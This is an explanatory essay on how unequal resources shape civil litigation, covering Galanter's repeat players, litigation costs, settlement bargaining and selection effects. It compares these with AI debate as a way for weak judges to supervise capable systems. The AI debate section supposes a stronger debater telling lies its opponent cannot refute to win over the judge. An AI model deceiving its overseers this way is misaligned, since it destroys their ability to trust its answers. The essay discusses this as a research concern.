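# Unequal resources in litigation and AI debate: repeat players, attrition and who wins

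## How lawsuits and AI debates are fought, and what each side must spend

In civil litigation, a plaintiff asks a court to make a defendant pay money or change its conduct. Under the adversarial system used in the United States and other common-law countries, the two sides find the evidence and make the arguments, mostly at their own expense, and a judge or jury with no stake in the dispute decides between them. AI debate is a similar contest in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Researchers hope it will yield reliable answers from systems too capable for people to check directly. Both methods assume that a contest tends to bring out the truth, and in both, one side may have far more resources than the other.

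Suppose a motorist insured by a large company runs a red light and hits another car, breaking its driver's leg. The injured driver's lawsuit will usually name the motorist. But the insurer hires the defence lawyers, decides whether to settle and pays any award up to the policy's limit, so in practice the injured driver is suing the insurer. The law professor Marc Galanter used this pair in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) to illustrate his two types of party. The accident victim is a "one-shotter", who goes to court rarely, and the insurer is a "repeat player", with many similar cases and little at stake in any one of them.

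### Paying for a lawyer

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers whether it wins or loses. Few injured people with medical bills can pay a lawyer by the hour, so most injury plaintiffs sign a contingency fee agreement, which gives the lawyer a share of any recovery and no fee if there is none. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, studied the reports that lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx must file when such a case ends. The fee was almost always a third of the recovery after expenses, the most that New York courts allow. When the client recovered nothing, the lawyer also bore the expenses of the case.

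The lawyer is in effect an investor in the claim, and usually in many others, which gives the driver some of the insurer's staying power. There is evidence that this helps people at least to start a claim. *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice* (Helland and Klerman, 2024) found that people in poorer parts of New York City make injury claims at a higher rate than those in richer parts, partly because they are injured more often. For large claims the rates were about the same. But a contingency fee does not help a tenant facing eviction or a debtor facing a collection suit, because a successful defence produces no money to share.

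Many other countries, including England, make the loser pay a large part of the winner's legal costs. IAALS's *Allocating the Costs of Discovery* (2014), from a research institute at the University of Denver, calls the United States unlikely to adopt such a system. Neither rule is clearly better for someone like the driver. If a $30,000 claim costs $40,000 to prove, even a driver who is certain to win would lose money under the American rule by pursuing it to the end. Loser-pays would fix that, but a driver who would only probably win would risk having to pay both sides' lawyers. An insurer with thousands of cases can treat that risk as an ordinary business cost.

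### Filing, and the bill by stage

Starting the suit is cheap. The driver's lawyer files a complaint, which describes the injury and how the defendant caused it, and delivers a copy to the other side. The federal judiciary's guide, U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, notes that a court can waive the filing fee for a plaintiff who cannot afford it. The defence must then respond, generally within 21 days in federal court, so the insurer already has to spend money. The defence can answer the complaint or move to dismiss it, for instance because it describes no wrong the law recognises, and the driver's lawyer must then spend time replying.

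The best breakdown of the later stages is in *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (2013), for which Hannaford-Agor and Waters asked experienced trial lawyers how many hours each stage of a typical car-injury case takes. Multiplying the median hours by the median hourly rates, and adding $5,000 for one expert witness, gives the following costs for each side in 2012 dollars.

| Stage | Median hours per side | Cost per side |
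|---|---|---|
| Filing and first research | 12.5 | $2,383 |
| Discovery | 42 | $8,700 |
| Settlement talks | 15 | $3,255 |
| Pretrial motions | 20 | $3,760 |
| Trial | 90 | $22,050 |
| After the verdict, including any appeal | 16.5 | $3,090 |
| Total | 196 | $43,238 |

These figures are rough. Only 312 of about 6,500 members of a selective lawyers' society answered the survey, and many of them found it hard to picture a "typical" case. The total also varied widely, from about $18,000 a side at the 25th percentile to $109,000 at the 75th. Much of the cost of a lawsuit evidently depends on how hard the lawyers choose to fight it. Car crash cases are at the cheap end of the range, since the same method gives a median of $122,000 for a professional malpractice case.

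### Discovery and motions

Discovery is the stage before trial at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. It became broadly available in federal courts in 1938. McKenna and Wiggins (1998) recount in *Empirical Research on Civil Discovery* that it was meant to end trial by ambush and encourage realistic settlements by letting each side see the other's evidence. The rules left the process largely to the lawyers, and it was up to a side that thought a request went too far to object.

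In discovery, one side can directly raise the other's costs, because the side that receives a request ordinarily pays to comply with it. The Supreme Court restated that presumption in 1978. The committee behind the 2015 amendments to the federal rules told courts to keep assuming it, in a note quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group. The insurer's lawyers can ask for years of medical and employment records and question the driver under oath for hours. The driver's lawyer has to prepare for all of this and attend the questioning.

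The driver can do the same to the insurer, and a large organisation has far more to search. In one music-industry case that IAALS cites, a party estimated that answering a single document request could cost as much as $9.75 million. In a RAND study of very large companies, review, which is mostly lawyers reading, made up 73 percent of the cost of producing electronic documents, and collecting and processing them made up the rest. So discovery favours whichever side has less to hand over, which in a suit between a person and a company is usually the person. A two-car collision may not generate many documents on either side, though, which reduces the driver's advantage.

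Judges can also limit discovery and shift its cost. The federal rule on the scope of discovery, whose 2015 text EDRM's *Rule 26* reproduces, limits requests to what is proportional to the case. The factors a judge weighs include the amount in dispute, the parties' resources and their access to the information. A judge can also order the side asking for documents to pay for them. Many lawsuits involve little or no discovery, though, so it is unclear how often these powers matter. In a 1978 study of more than 3,000 federal cases that McKenna and Wiggins review, 52 percent had no formal discovery and fewer than 5 percent had more than ten requests. A 1988 study of state courts found no discovery in 42 percent of cases. Both studies predate the widespread use of e-mail, so they are weak evidence about what a case with expensive discovery costs today, but they do suggest that heavily contested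 discovery was never the norm.

After discovery, either side may move for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because no real dispute of fact remains. The insurer's lawyers may well have a motion from the last case like this one. The driver's lawyer has to answer it or risk losing the whole case without a trial. Such motions are much more common in some courts than in others. Summary judgment and similar rulings ended about 13 percent of the federal cases in one careful study, while in the New York injury data judges and juries together decided under 2 percent of cases.

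### Settlement

The two sides can settle at any point, and judges encourage them to. Trials have become very rare. Federal courts closed 5,333 motor-vehicle injury suits between citizens of different states in the year to September 2025, and only 37 of them, or 0.7 percent, reached trial (U.S. Courts, *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*, 2025). Among federal civil cases of every kind, the share fell from 4.3 percent in 1990 to 0.4 percent in 2025 (U.S. Courts, *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*, 2025). In state courts, which hear most car-crash suits, about 4 percent of injury cases went to trial in 2005, when the Bureau of Justice Statistics last counted them in detail.

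The other cases did not necessarily all settle. Helland and colleagues found remarkably little evidence for the common claim that 95 percent of cases do. Of the 292,689 New York claims they studied, 84 percent settled, 13 percent ended when the client gave up the claim, 1.3 percent went to a decision, and the rest were unclear. Nearly half ended before anyone filed a suit, and Shavell (2026) points out that studies of court files miss settlements reached before filing entirely. Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009) showed in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* that the rate also depends on what one is trying to measure. A researcher who wants to know how often plaintiffs get something needs a different count from one who wants to know how often a judge is spared a decision. The New York figures also don't show how many of the 13 percent who gave up had bad claims and how many ran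 out of patience.

Even so, the prospect of trial affects cases that never reach one, because each side bargains with the cost of a trial in mind. Suppose the driver has an even chance of winning $60,000, which makes the claim worth $30,000 on average. Suppose also that a trial and its aftermath would cost each side another $25,000, about what the table implies. Going to trial would then be worth $5,000 to the driver's side, while the insurer would expect to lose $55,000, including its own legal costs. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both better off than a trial would. The strength of the case sets the middle of that range, which widens as trial costs rise. A party that can push up its opponent's costs can shift the range in its own favour without improving its case.

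One old estimate suggests that real settlements fall at a point in the range fairly favorable to plaintiffs. *Settlement Out of Court*, which analyzed files that insurance companies closed in 1974 and 1976, estimated that the average settlement was 74 percent of the potential verdict, and much closer to the most the defendant would have paid than to the least the plaintiff would have taken. But the estimate depends on the assumptions of a bargaining model that the data could not test directly.

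The two sides also face risk differently. In the New York data, the average settlement was $89,168 and the average result of a decided case was $92,534. Yet plaintiffs recovered money in only 29 percent of the decided cases, so the typical plaintiff who went to a decision got nothing. An insurer with thousands of claims can be indifferent between settling and going to a decision because the averages are so close, but the driver has only one case.

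In small claims, the lawyer's fee may also be too small to cover a trial. Helland and colleagues report that the median New York settlement was $12,000 and that expenses other than the lawyer's fee took about 3 percent of the recovery in the median case. A one-third fee then comes to roughly $3,900, which covers about 14 hours of a senior lawyer's time at the survey's median rate, while a trial takes 90 hours of professional time. Both sides can work this out, and the insurer's claims staff make the same calculation every day.

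### Trial and appeal

If talks fail, the driver has the burden of proof, which in a civil case means convincing the jury that the claim is more likely true than not (the "preponderance of the evidence"). This standard is much lower than the criminal one, but the plaintiff still bears the risk of missing evidence. If the driver cannot afford the expert who would explain why the leg will never heal properly, the jury may award nothing for the lasting injury. Trial is also the most expensive stage, at about half of the total cost in the table, and each side has to prepare for every witness the other calls. Some parties settle while the jury is deliberating, according to U.S. Courts.

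The loser may appeal. The higher court works from the written record of the trial and mainly looks for legal errors, so an appeal usually costs less than a trial. But a driver who won at trial must pay a lawyer to defend the win, or find one willing to wait for payment. The insurer can afford to use the same appeal to seek a better rule for its next thousand cases.

### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska, and the other says Bali,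 which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, rather than compare every possible destination. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his colleagues treat as something to test.

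The original proposal for AI debate compares debaters to advocates in court. Lawyers and expert witnesses explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them but must still decide, which is roughly the position of a person judging two systems that know more than any person does. Irving and colleagues thought that learning when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates, but they also saw differences. A defence lawyer has to defend the client, whereas a debater may pick any answer, including the same one as its opponent. A debater can also win by refuting a single point, while a trial lawyer who leaves the other side's remaining points unanswered risks losing.

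In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, one program argued for the true label of a handwritten digit and another for a false one, by revealing a few pixels of the image to a weak judge. The judge was right 88.9 percent of the time when the programs chose six pixels, and 59.4 percent when the six were random. But both programs used the same search method with the same budget for each move, so the experiment could not show what happens when the lying program can search more than its opponent. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debaters need to be "approximately matched in strength", since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute. Their solution was to have copies of one system play both sides.

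A court cannot make the driver and the insurer identical opponents. Even in AI debate, where both sides can be copies of the same model, a limit on statements restricts what the judge reads but not how much compute (calculation) each debater uses to choose its words. If one side can use far more money or compute than the other, does the verdict still depend on who is right?

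## Galanter's case that repeat players come out ahead

Galanter argued that who the parties are can affect the result of a case even when the judge is fair. He assumed that judges apply the rules the same way to everyone and looked for the advantages that would remain. Galanter (1999) recalled in *Farther Along* that about a dozen law reviews had rejected the article. One editor called it fascinating but objected that anyone could see that people with little money or power were increasingly turning to the courts for protection.

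### What makes a repeat player

Galanter's repeat player has many similar cases, little at stake in each, and the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shotter can't manage its claim as routine business. The claim may be very large for the person's means, like the injured driver's, or too small to be worth enforcing, as in Galanter's example of a shopper who gets short weight from a store. Hardly anyone would sue over a few missing ounces, so the store can keep the money even though the law is on the shopper's side.

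Many parties fall somewhere on a continuum between these two types. A professional burglar is in court often enough to learn how to trade information about old burglaries for a lighter sentence. A taxpayer will get another bill next year but can probably afford to fight only once.

Galanter claimed that most repeat players in the United States are larger and richer than most one-shotters, and that being a repeat player adds to the advantages they already have. Wealth and experience in court don't always go together, though. A destitute alcoholic whom the police keep arresting may be in court more often than most companies, but he has nothing to bargain with and no means of planning ahead. A wealthy person on trial for a crime may never have been in court before and could lose everything. A government agency sometimes uses its experience on behalf of poor people. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer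 (1999) point out in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* that readers often take Galanter to mean that the rich always win, which he did not say.

### Nine advantages

Galanter listed nine advantages of the repeat player. The first is that it can prepare for a dispute before one arises. A landlord writes the lease and requires a security deposit, so if they later disagree about damage, the landlord already has the money and the tenant has to sue for it. Some lenders renewed loans, or issued new ones to pay off the old, in a way that often kept a borrower's debts alive through bankruptcy. Grossman and colleagues add the arbitration clause, which has become common in standard contracts since 1974 and sends any dispute to an arbitrator (a private judge) instead of a court. The company that writes the contract also selects the arbitrator and the procedures.

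Second, expertise makes each new case cheaper. An insurer can leave routine injury claims to its adjusters, who are not lawyers but negotiate such claims all day. The driver usually has no equivalent and must either hire a lawyer or negotiate alone against someone who has done it hundreds of times.

The third advantage is familiarity with the people who run the court. Herbert Jacob, whose 1969 study Galanter quotes, described a small claims clerk who grouped the cases of the heaviest users so that they didn't have to come in every day. Jacob saw no other favouritism, but the clerk was more inclined to believe a creditor he knew than a debtor he had never met. In Detroit's landlord-tenant court, Mosier and Soble (1973) saw clerks helping landlords fill out their forms. The court also waited about 45 minutes for a late landlord before dismissing the case, but did not wait for late tenants.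 When the observers asked why, the court began giving tenants 30 minutes, so at least some of the bias seems to have been habit.

Fourth, a repeat player has a bargaining reputation to protect. If an insurer announces that it never pays more than $20,000 for a certain injury, the driver's lawyer has some reason to believe it, because paying more once would raise the price of every later claim. The driver can also name a final figure, but the insurer has less reason to believe it because the driver has no later claims to protect.

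Galanter allowed an exception here. A one-shotter will never deal with the opponent again, so they can fight as hard as they like without fear of reprisal in the next case. The advantage may shift to them if they can do real damage and can convince the other side that they will, whatever the consequences for themselves. Seeming a little irrational helps, and an individual can sometimes keep that up better than a company can. But both conditions are hard to meet. Most one-shotters can't afford to hurt a large opponent, and those who can must convince it that they would ruin themselves to do so.

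Galanter also described people who fight on because settling would be no better than losing. In his example, a doctor faces ten charges of illegal abortion, and the prosecutor offers a suspended sentence in exchange for a guilty plea to one. The plea would still end the doctor's career, while each year of delay brings another year of income. A prisoner challenging a conviction is in a similar position, with unlimited time and nothing more to lose.

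The fifth advantage is that repeat players can play the odds. Suppose the driver has an even chance of winning $200,000, and the insurer offers $60,000. The claim is worth $100,000 on average, but a driver with medical debts may well take the offer rather than risk getting nothing. An insurer with a hundred such claims can make the same offer every time and absorb large losses to the few drivers who refuse it. Studies of car-injury claims in the 1960s found that insurers underpaid large claims but overpaid small ones, apparently because fighting the small ones cost more than they were worth. This advantage therefore seems to matter mainly when the stakes are high for the claimant.

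Sixth, repeat players can lobby for better rules. A good rule benefits them again and again, and there are usually few enough of them to organise. Galanter cites a study of parking rules near a pier, which gradually came to favour the shipping company and the longshoremen, who were always there, over one-time visitors. Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, suspects that lobbying matters far more than anything repeat players do in court. He expects a dollar spent on lobbyists or public relations buys much more favourable law than a dollar spent on litigation.

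### Playing for rules in court

The seventh advantage is the best known. A lawsuit can set a precedent for later cases as well as produce a result for the two parties. Parents fighting over custody of their only child care about the result and have no reason to care about the future of custody law. A repeat player may care more about the precedent than the result. It can settle cases likely to make bad law for it, even on generous terms, and fight those likely to make good law. If it does this consistently, the precedents will come to favour it, even if every judge decides every case correctly on the facts.

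Galanter took his main example from Macaulay's *Law and the Balance of Power* (1966), a study of car manufacturers and their dealers. A 1956 federal law allowed a dealer to sue a manufacturer that had not acted in "good faith", for instance in cancelling the dealer's franchise. The case might be very important to the dealer, but few of these suits could cost a manufacturer much. The manufacturers wanted a reading of "good faith" that their field staff could work with, so a manufacturer could afford to put $40,000 worth of lawyers' time into a case it could have settled for $10,000.

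Whether fighting the case makes sense depends on how many cases will follow. Suppose the manufacturer expects twenty more similar disputes. A win would take $5,000 off the cost of each, while a loss would add $5,000 to each and also require $20,000 in damages now. Fighting is then better than settling if the chance of winning is above about 68 percent. If there were no later disputes, the manufacturer should settle even if it were certain to win, because the lawyers would cost four times as much as the settlement.

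This also explains why a manufacturer would choose its cases carefully. At even odds, it should settle. Macaulay described how manufacturers could defend and appeal the cases where the facts were bad for the dealer, and pay off the dealers whose facts were good. The dealers went along, because most wanted money rather than a precedent. Their lawyers had usually never argued a case under the law before, and a lawyer on a contingency fee could spend only limited time on one. The manufacturers' lawyers could reuse and improve the same brief from case to case, and advise the company on what records to keep for the next suit.

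The courts later read the law narrowly, generally requiring a dealer to prove coercion. The dealers lost that contest over precedent but still came out better than before. Manufacturers set up their own procedures for reviewing cancellations, and Galanter reports from Macaulay's study that the law's main effect was to improve the dealers' bargaining position in those private negotiations.

Catherine Albiston (1999) described another way precedents might come to favour the stronger side. She studied lawsuits under the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, which gives many American workers the right to unpaid leave, and argued that employers could build favourable precedents through summary judgment and the appeals that follow it, even while losing most individual disputes. Lempert thinks she identified a real mechanism but did not show that repeat play drives it. The employers may not have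 been frequent defendants in such cases, and their lawyers may have asked for summary judgment as a matter of routine.

The last two advantages concern what happens after a rule is made. Many rules have little effect on daily life, and the eighth advantage is being able to predict which ones will matter. For example, new state legislation gave tenants more defences against eviction, including one for cases where the landlord had broken the lease. Mosier and Soble found that landlords in the Detroit court still got everything they asked for in 97 percent of cases. Tenants raised the new defences in only 3 percent, though many more probably had valid ones. A landlord who knew the court well could have let such a law pass and saved the money to oppose one that would cost more.

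Ninth, a repeat player can pay to have the rules that favour it enforced. Even a court judgment only gives the winner a right to collect. Galanter reports that in one county's small claims court, 31 percent of winning individuals and small businesses without lawyers collected at least half of what they were owed, compared with 55 percent of corporations and small businesses with lawyers. But expertise in collecting debts is of limited use against someone with no money. Lempert cites later research in which individuals who beat an organisation were likely to collect in full, while companies that beat individuals often collected only a fraction.

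### Who sues whom

Galanter sorted lawsuits into four boxes according to which type of party was on each side.

| | One-shotter sues | Repeat player sues |
|---|---|---|
| **Against a one-shotter** | Box I: divorce, child custody, quarrels between neighbours | Box II: lender against debtor, landlord against tenant, prosecutor against accused |
| **Against a repeat player** | Box III: injured person against insurer, tenant against landlord, car dealer against manufacturer | Box IV: union against company, regulator against regulated firm |

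Galanter thought that the great majority of litigation fell in Box II, including every really common kind of case except divorces, commitment hearings and personal injury claims. He cites a sample of 7,900 civil cases from three cities, in which businesses and governments were the plaintiffs in almost six out of ten cases and individuals were the defendants in two thirds. So in the typical civil case, unlike the injured driver's, a company sues a person, often over a debt, and the court handles the claim as one of a large batch. Grossman and colleagues write that in many of these cases the court acts more as an office for registering results than as a place to argue about them.

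Cases in Box III are rarer, except for injury claims, which contingency fees make affordable. In other cases, a one-shotter usually sues a large organisation only once their relationship is over, for example after a company has fired an employee or cancelled a franchise.

In the other two boxes, neither side has the repeat player's advantage, because both parties are of the same type. In Box I, over 90 percent of divorces went uncontested, and the contested cases in this box were often bitter fights between people who had once been close. In Box IV, companies that do business with each other usually have too much to lose by suing, so they settle their differences privately. Galanter expected more lawsuits where one side was a government, since nobody can easily stop dealing with a government, or where the parties disagreed about a principle and couldn't compromise.

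### Lawyers, courts and rules

Hiring a lawyer removes only part of the one-shotter's disadvantage. An experienced injury lawyer is a repeat player too, and knows the insurer, the judges and the going rate for a broken leg. Galanter accepted that such specialists could make up for most of the gap in expertise. But they can't write the contract before the dispute begins, and professional ethics limits how far they can trade one case against another. They may not ask one injured client to give up a good claim for the sake of the rest, though a company's lawyer may advise it to drop one case to protect its position in fifty others.

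The lawyer's own interests can also differ from the client's. According to a 1970 study that Galanter cites, in all but the largest injury claims a lawyer loses money by preparing thoroughly instead of settling early. Lempert agrees that a lawyer may be more tempted to sell out a client who will never come back than a company that provides steady work. But he thinks Galanter and most of those who followed him paid too little attention to how much a one-shotter gains by hiring a lawyer who is a repeat player.

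Galanter reported in 1999 that American businesses' share of legal services purchased rose from 39 percent in 1967 to 51 percent in 1992, while individuals' share fell from 55 to 40 percent. He thought corporations were generally better at litigation than individuals, although they make plenty of mistakes in court because they have to act through employees with their own ambitions and limited views.

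Courts add to the repeat player's advantage because they are passive and overloaded. They wait for someone to bring a case and rely on the parties for evidence. They also have far more cases than they can hear in full, and the resulting delay makes a claim more expensive to pursue and encourages judges to push for settlements. The delay mostly helps whoever already has the money or property in dispute, usually the repeat player, though it can also help a defendant out on bail.

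Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, described the problem in a 1995 case that Grossman and colleagues quote. A worker named Russell claimed his employer had fired him because of his race and age, but he had too little evidence beyond his own testimony to get past summary judgment. Citing Galanter, Posner observed that such a worker can rarely expect to win enough to justify paying for more evidence, while the employer has good reason to spend heavily to discourage other suits. He admitted the court could not be confident the employer was innocent, but Russell still lost. Posner thought the court could not lighten the burden on workers without taking away procedural rights that employers had under settled law, and these rights also help separate real discrimination claims from false ones.

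Complex rules favour whoever can pay someone to understand them. Galanter also argued that rules may come to favour the powerful even if each was a fair compromise when it was new. Views of what is fair change over time, and many rules fall out of step with them. Lawmakers and judges can update only some of these rules, and tend to choose the ones that somebody presses them to update. Organised groups are better at pressing, so they get their updates promptly while others wait, and the rules as a whole increasingly favour them.

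### Organising the one-shotters

Galanter considered four kinds of reform: better rules, more courts, more lawyers, and organising one-shotters so that they could act as repeat players. He had most hope for the last. He thought that weaker parties were often less short of favourable rules than of anything else, as the Detroit tenants show. They lacked someone who could plan over many cases and would then demand better lawyers, courts and rules.

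Some groups had already done this. A songwriter can't pursue every bar that plays a song without paying, but ASCAP, which manages performing rights, can do so for thousands of songwriters. In its campaign against agreements that barred Black families from buying homes, the civil rights organisation NAACP chose clients whose cases would advance the cause. This made it the only repeat player in its cases against neighbourhood associations. Class actions, in which one suit covers many people's claims, can also make a single loss so large that even a big company can no longer risk losing some cases to do better overall.

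The number of cases alone can change how an agency behaves, even if the law stays the same. A lawyer at Mobilization for Youth, a New York antipoverty group, explained that the city's welfare department could pay to settle one client's case and change nothing else, but a thousand such cases forced it to change how it treated everyone.

But some people are very hard to organise. A large group whose members each have little to gain may never organise at all. Home buyers can't easily unite against home sellers, because the same people are often both, and the same is true of careless drivers and accident victims. Organising can also recreate the original problem on a smaller scale, since a worker with a grievance against the union is then a one-shotter facing a repeat player.

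Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, thinks that much of the influence of Galanter's article comes from combining two arguments. The first is that parties with more resources tend to win because they are more likely to be repeat players, and the second is that weaker parties can organise and "come out less far behind". Epp sees evidence for both. He cites Michael McCann's research on the movement for equal pay, which found that organised workers could use the law to change policy, and Beth Harris's study of legal services lawyers who helped establish a right to housing for homeless families in some states. Large employers have responded by setting up their own systems for handling complaints, where the mediators are mostly managers. Galanter had predicted that reform would move some disputes from the courts into private systems like these.

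### Experience or money?

Epp treats resources and repeat play as parts of the same explanation, but Lempert wants to separate them and argues that nobody has shown that repeat play matters much by itself. A person with many convictions has more experience of criminal courts than a first offender, but gets a heavier sentence and may also do worse at trial if the jury hears about the earlier crimes. Experience without money doesn't seem to help much there. The usual tactics can backfire even for people with money. In a tax audit study that Epp discusses, high-status taxpayers who sent a professional representative did worse than they would have done alone, because they lost the trust that an auditor would otherwise have given them.

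Lempert guesses that repeat play helps mainly those who already have wealth and power, and that it is one of their lesser advantages. To test this, researchers would have to compare powerful parties who litigate often with equally powerful ones who rarely do. One study of Russian companies came close to this comparison. It found no consistent benefit from repeat play, but it looked at how the companies managed disputes, not at who won. Most American research compares organisations with individuals, and the two differ in both experience and money.

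## The case that winning records do not measure an advantage

Parties decide which disputes reach a judge, so a party that chooses well can win often without any advantage in court. This complicates the obvious test of Galanter's thesis, which is to count how often each type of party wins.

Suppose a firm faces 100 claims, 50 strong and 50 weak. It settles 40 of the strong ones and goes to trial on the other 60 claims. The judge decides every case correctly, so the firm defeats the 50 weak claims and loses to the 10 strong ones, winning 83 percent of its trials. If all 100 claims had gone to trial, it would have won half. The firm had to pay 40 claimants to get this record, and all 50 people with strong claims received some money, but the court's decisions show only 10 successful claimants and 50 unsuccessful ones.

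This distortion is known as a selection effect, and it can begin before anyone talks about settling. Eisenberg and Farber (1996), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, assume that individuals differ more than companies do in how costly they find it to sue. Some people will go to court over a weak claim that a company would write off, so individuals might lose more often even if courts treated both alike. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), which compares published and unpublished decisions in job discrimination cases, warns that the disputes people choose to litigate or appeal are not a representative sample of all disputes.

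### Why close cases go to trial

In the example, only the firm chose which cases went to trial. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which cases would go to trial if both sides chose sensibly. They predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whether the law was generous or harsh to them.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model with car-crash claims lined up by how careless the motorist was. The legal standard is a point on that line. In the model, courts make no mistakes, so the plaintiff wins every case in which the motorist was more careless than the standard allows and loses every other case.

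The two sides know the standard, but they don't know exactly where their own case lies. Each makes an estimate with some random error and works out from it how likely the plaintiff is to win. They then compare a trial with a settlement. Let *p* be the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *d* the defendant's estimate of the same chance, and *J* the award. *C* is what a trial would cost the two sides together, and *S* is what a settlement would cost them. The case goes to trial when

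*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

A case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of their own chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than the extra cost of a trial as a share of the award. Otherwise both sides would prefer some settlement to a trial, and Priest and Klein assumed that they would find it.

Suppose the injured driver would receive $150,000 for winning, a trial would cost each side $25,000, and settling would cost nothing. The case then goes to trial only if the driver's estimate of the chance of winning exceeds the insurer's by more than about 33 percentage points. In a close case, an ordinary disagreement about the strength of the case can produce that gap. If the driver thinks the case falls exactly on the legal standard, the driver sees a 50 percent chance of winning. If the insurer thinks it falls one standard deviation (a typical-sized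 error) short, the insurer sees a 16 percent chance. The driver will refuse anything below $50,000 and the insurer will refuse to pay more than $49,000, so they go to trial.

The same disagreement hardly matters in a clear case. Suppose several witnesses saw the motorist run the red light, and the insurer's estimate is now two standard deviations beyond the standard and the driver's is three. The insurer then puts the driver's chance of winning at about 98 percent, and the driver puts it at about 99.9 percent. The driver would accept anything above about $125,000 and the insurer would pay up to about $172,000, so the case settles.

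The cases that go to trial therefore tend to lie near the legal standard. The better both sides predict outcomes, the closer these cases lie to it, and very close to the standard there are about as many cases on one side as on the other, so plaintiffs win about half of them. Priest and Klein argued for this even split with graphs and simulations, but it was not proved until more than thirty years later. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that as prediction errors shrink towards zero, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50 percent for almost any mix of disputes. They also found that a weaker claim, that settlement moves the win rate closer to 50 percent than it would otherwise be, is only sometimes true.

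If the model is right, a real advantage can fail to show up in win rates. For example, each motorist's carelessness might be rated from 0 to 100, with the law making the motorist liable at 50. The insurer's lawyers are so good that in practice claimants win only at 60. Claimants whose cases fall between 50 and 60 ought to win but would lose. Everyone involved knows this, so these claimants give up or settle for very little. The cases that reach trial are the ones around 60, and the insurer wins about half of them. It has gained on every claim between 50 and 60, but its trial record is the same as if its lawyers were ordinary.

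### Unequal stakes and unequal information

The even split requires both sides to have the same amount at stake, and a repeat player often has more. In the earlier example, the dealer had $20,000 at stake, while the car manufacturer had $220,000 at stake because it expected twenty more such disputes.

A larger stake makes a party more careful about which cases it takes to trial. The driver in the earlier example sees an even chance of winning $150,000 and wants at least $50,000 to settle. An insurer that cares only about this case will refuse to settle if it puts the driver's chance below about 17 percent. If a bad precedent would double the cost of losing, it will refuse only below about 8 percent. The insurer with more at stake therefore settles with more of the drivers who might beat it, and wins most of the remaining trials without having better lawyers. Lee and Klerman also proved the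 general result that when predictions are very accurate, the side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials.

The evidence for this effect is thin. Klerman and Lee describe a 1996 study by Daniel Kessler and colleagues that found plaintiffs' win rate at trial was 3.8 percent lower where defendants had more at stake, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. Repeat players may also have a reason to be less careful. *Choosing Sides On the Manipulation of Civil Litigation* (2024) compares companies that want a reputation as tough opponents to a monopolist that attacks one new competitor to scare off the next. A company that refuses to settle because it wants that reputation will presumably lose some bad cases at trial.

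Unequal information also moves win rates away from 50 percent. A hospital usually knows better than the patient whether its surgeon made a mistake. If the patient's lawyer makes one final demand, hospitals that were at fault will tend to pay it and the others will tend to refuse. Patients will then lose most of the trials, though many others will have been paid in settlements. The economist Keith Hylton showed in 1993 that in models like this the better-informed side generally wins more often, and in 1996 Steven Shavell proved that any win rate is possible, depending on the mix of disputes. Plaintiffs do win few malpractice trials, but doctors probably have more at stake than their patients as well as better information, so either could explain the low win rate.

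Both sides also have to predict the court's decisions well, and they may not. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) cites a study of one state supreme court in which most lawyers, particularly in civil cases, predicted the court's decisions poorly. The judges' own clerks found it very hard even after reading both sides' briefs. Only about one percent of cases reached trial, and Priest and Klein took this to mean that the rest had settled, from which they inferred that predictions were accurate. But judges end many cases on motions, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds. In other countries it is often 20 percent or lower.

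Priest and Klein also took the right-hand side of their formula to be about a third, because that is the usual contingency fee. But a client pays that share of any recovery whether the case settles or goes to trial, so the fee doesn't measure the added cost of a trial.

Most studies find that plaintiffs do not win half of trials. The best support for the prediction that they do comes from Joel Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995), which found win rates very close to half where only about a tenth of cases reached trial, and far from half where trials were common. Win rates have also changed over time. *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (Lahav and Siegelman, 2019) reports that plaintiffs won almost 70 percent of the federal civil cases decided in one quarter of 1985, but only about 30 percent in 2017. These figures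 include cases decided without a trial, so they do not test the model directly, but they show that real win rates can be far from a constant half.

Scholars still disagree about how much win rates reveal. Priest and Klein thought that win rates at trial revealed nothing about whether the law favoured plaintiffs. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, replied that selection is only partial, so a change in the law or in the quality of claims can still move the win rate. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue's study of job discrimination suits supports them. It found that plaintiffs won less often in recessions, when people who lose their jobs struggle to find new ones and are more willing to sue over a weak claim. If selection cancelled out every change, the win rate should not have fallen. Gelbach (2016) nevertheless calls Klerman and Lee's position "unduly optimistic".

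### Law, judges and courts that choose their cases

Even when selection can't explain a difference in win rates, the cause might not be resources. Before testing Galanter's thesis on sixteen state supreme courts, Wheeler and colleagues considered other reasons stronger parties might win.

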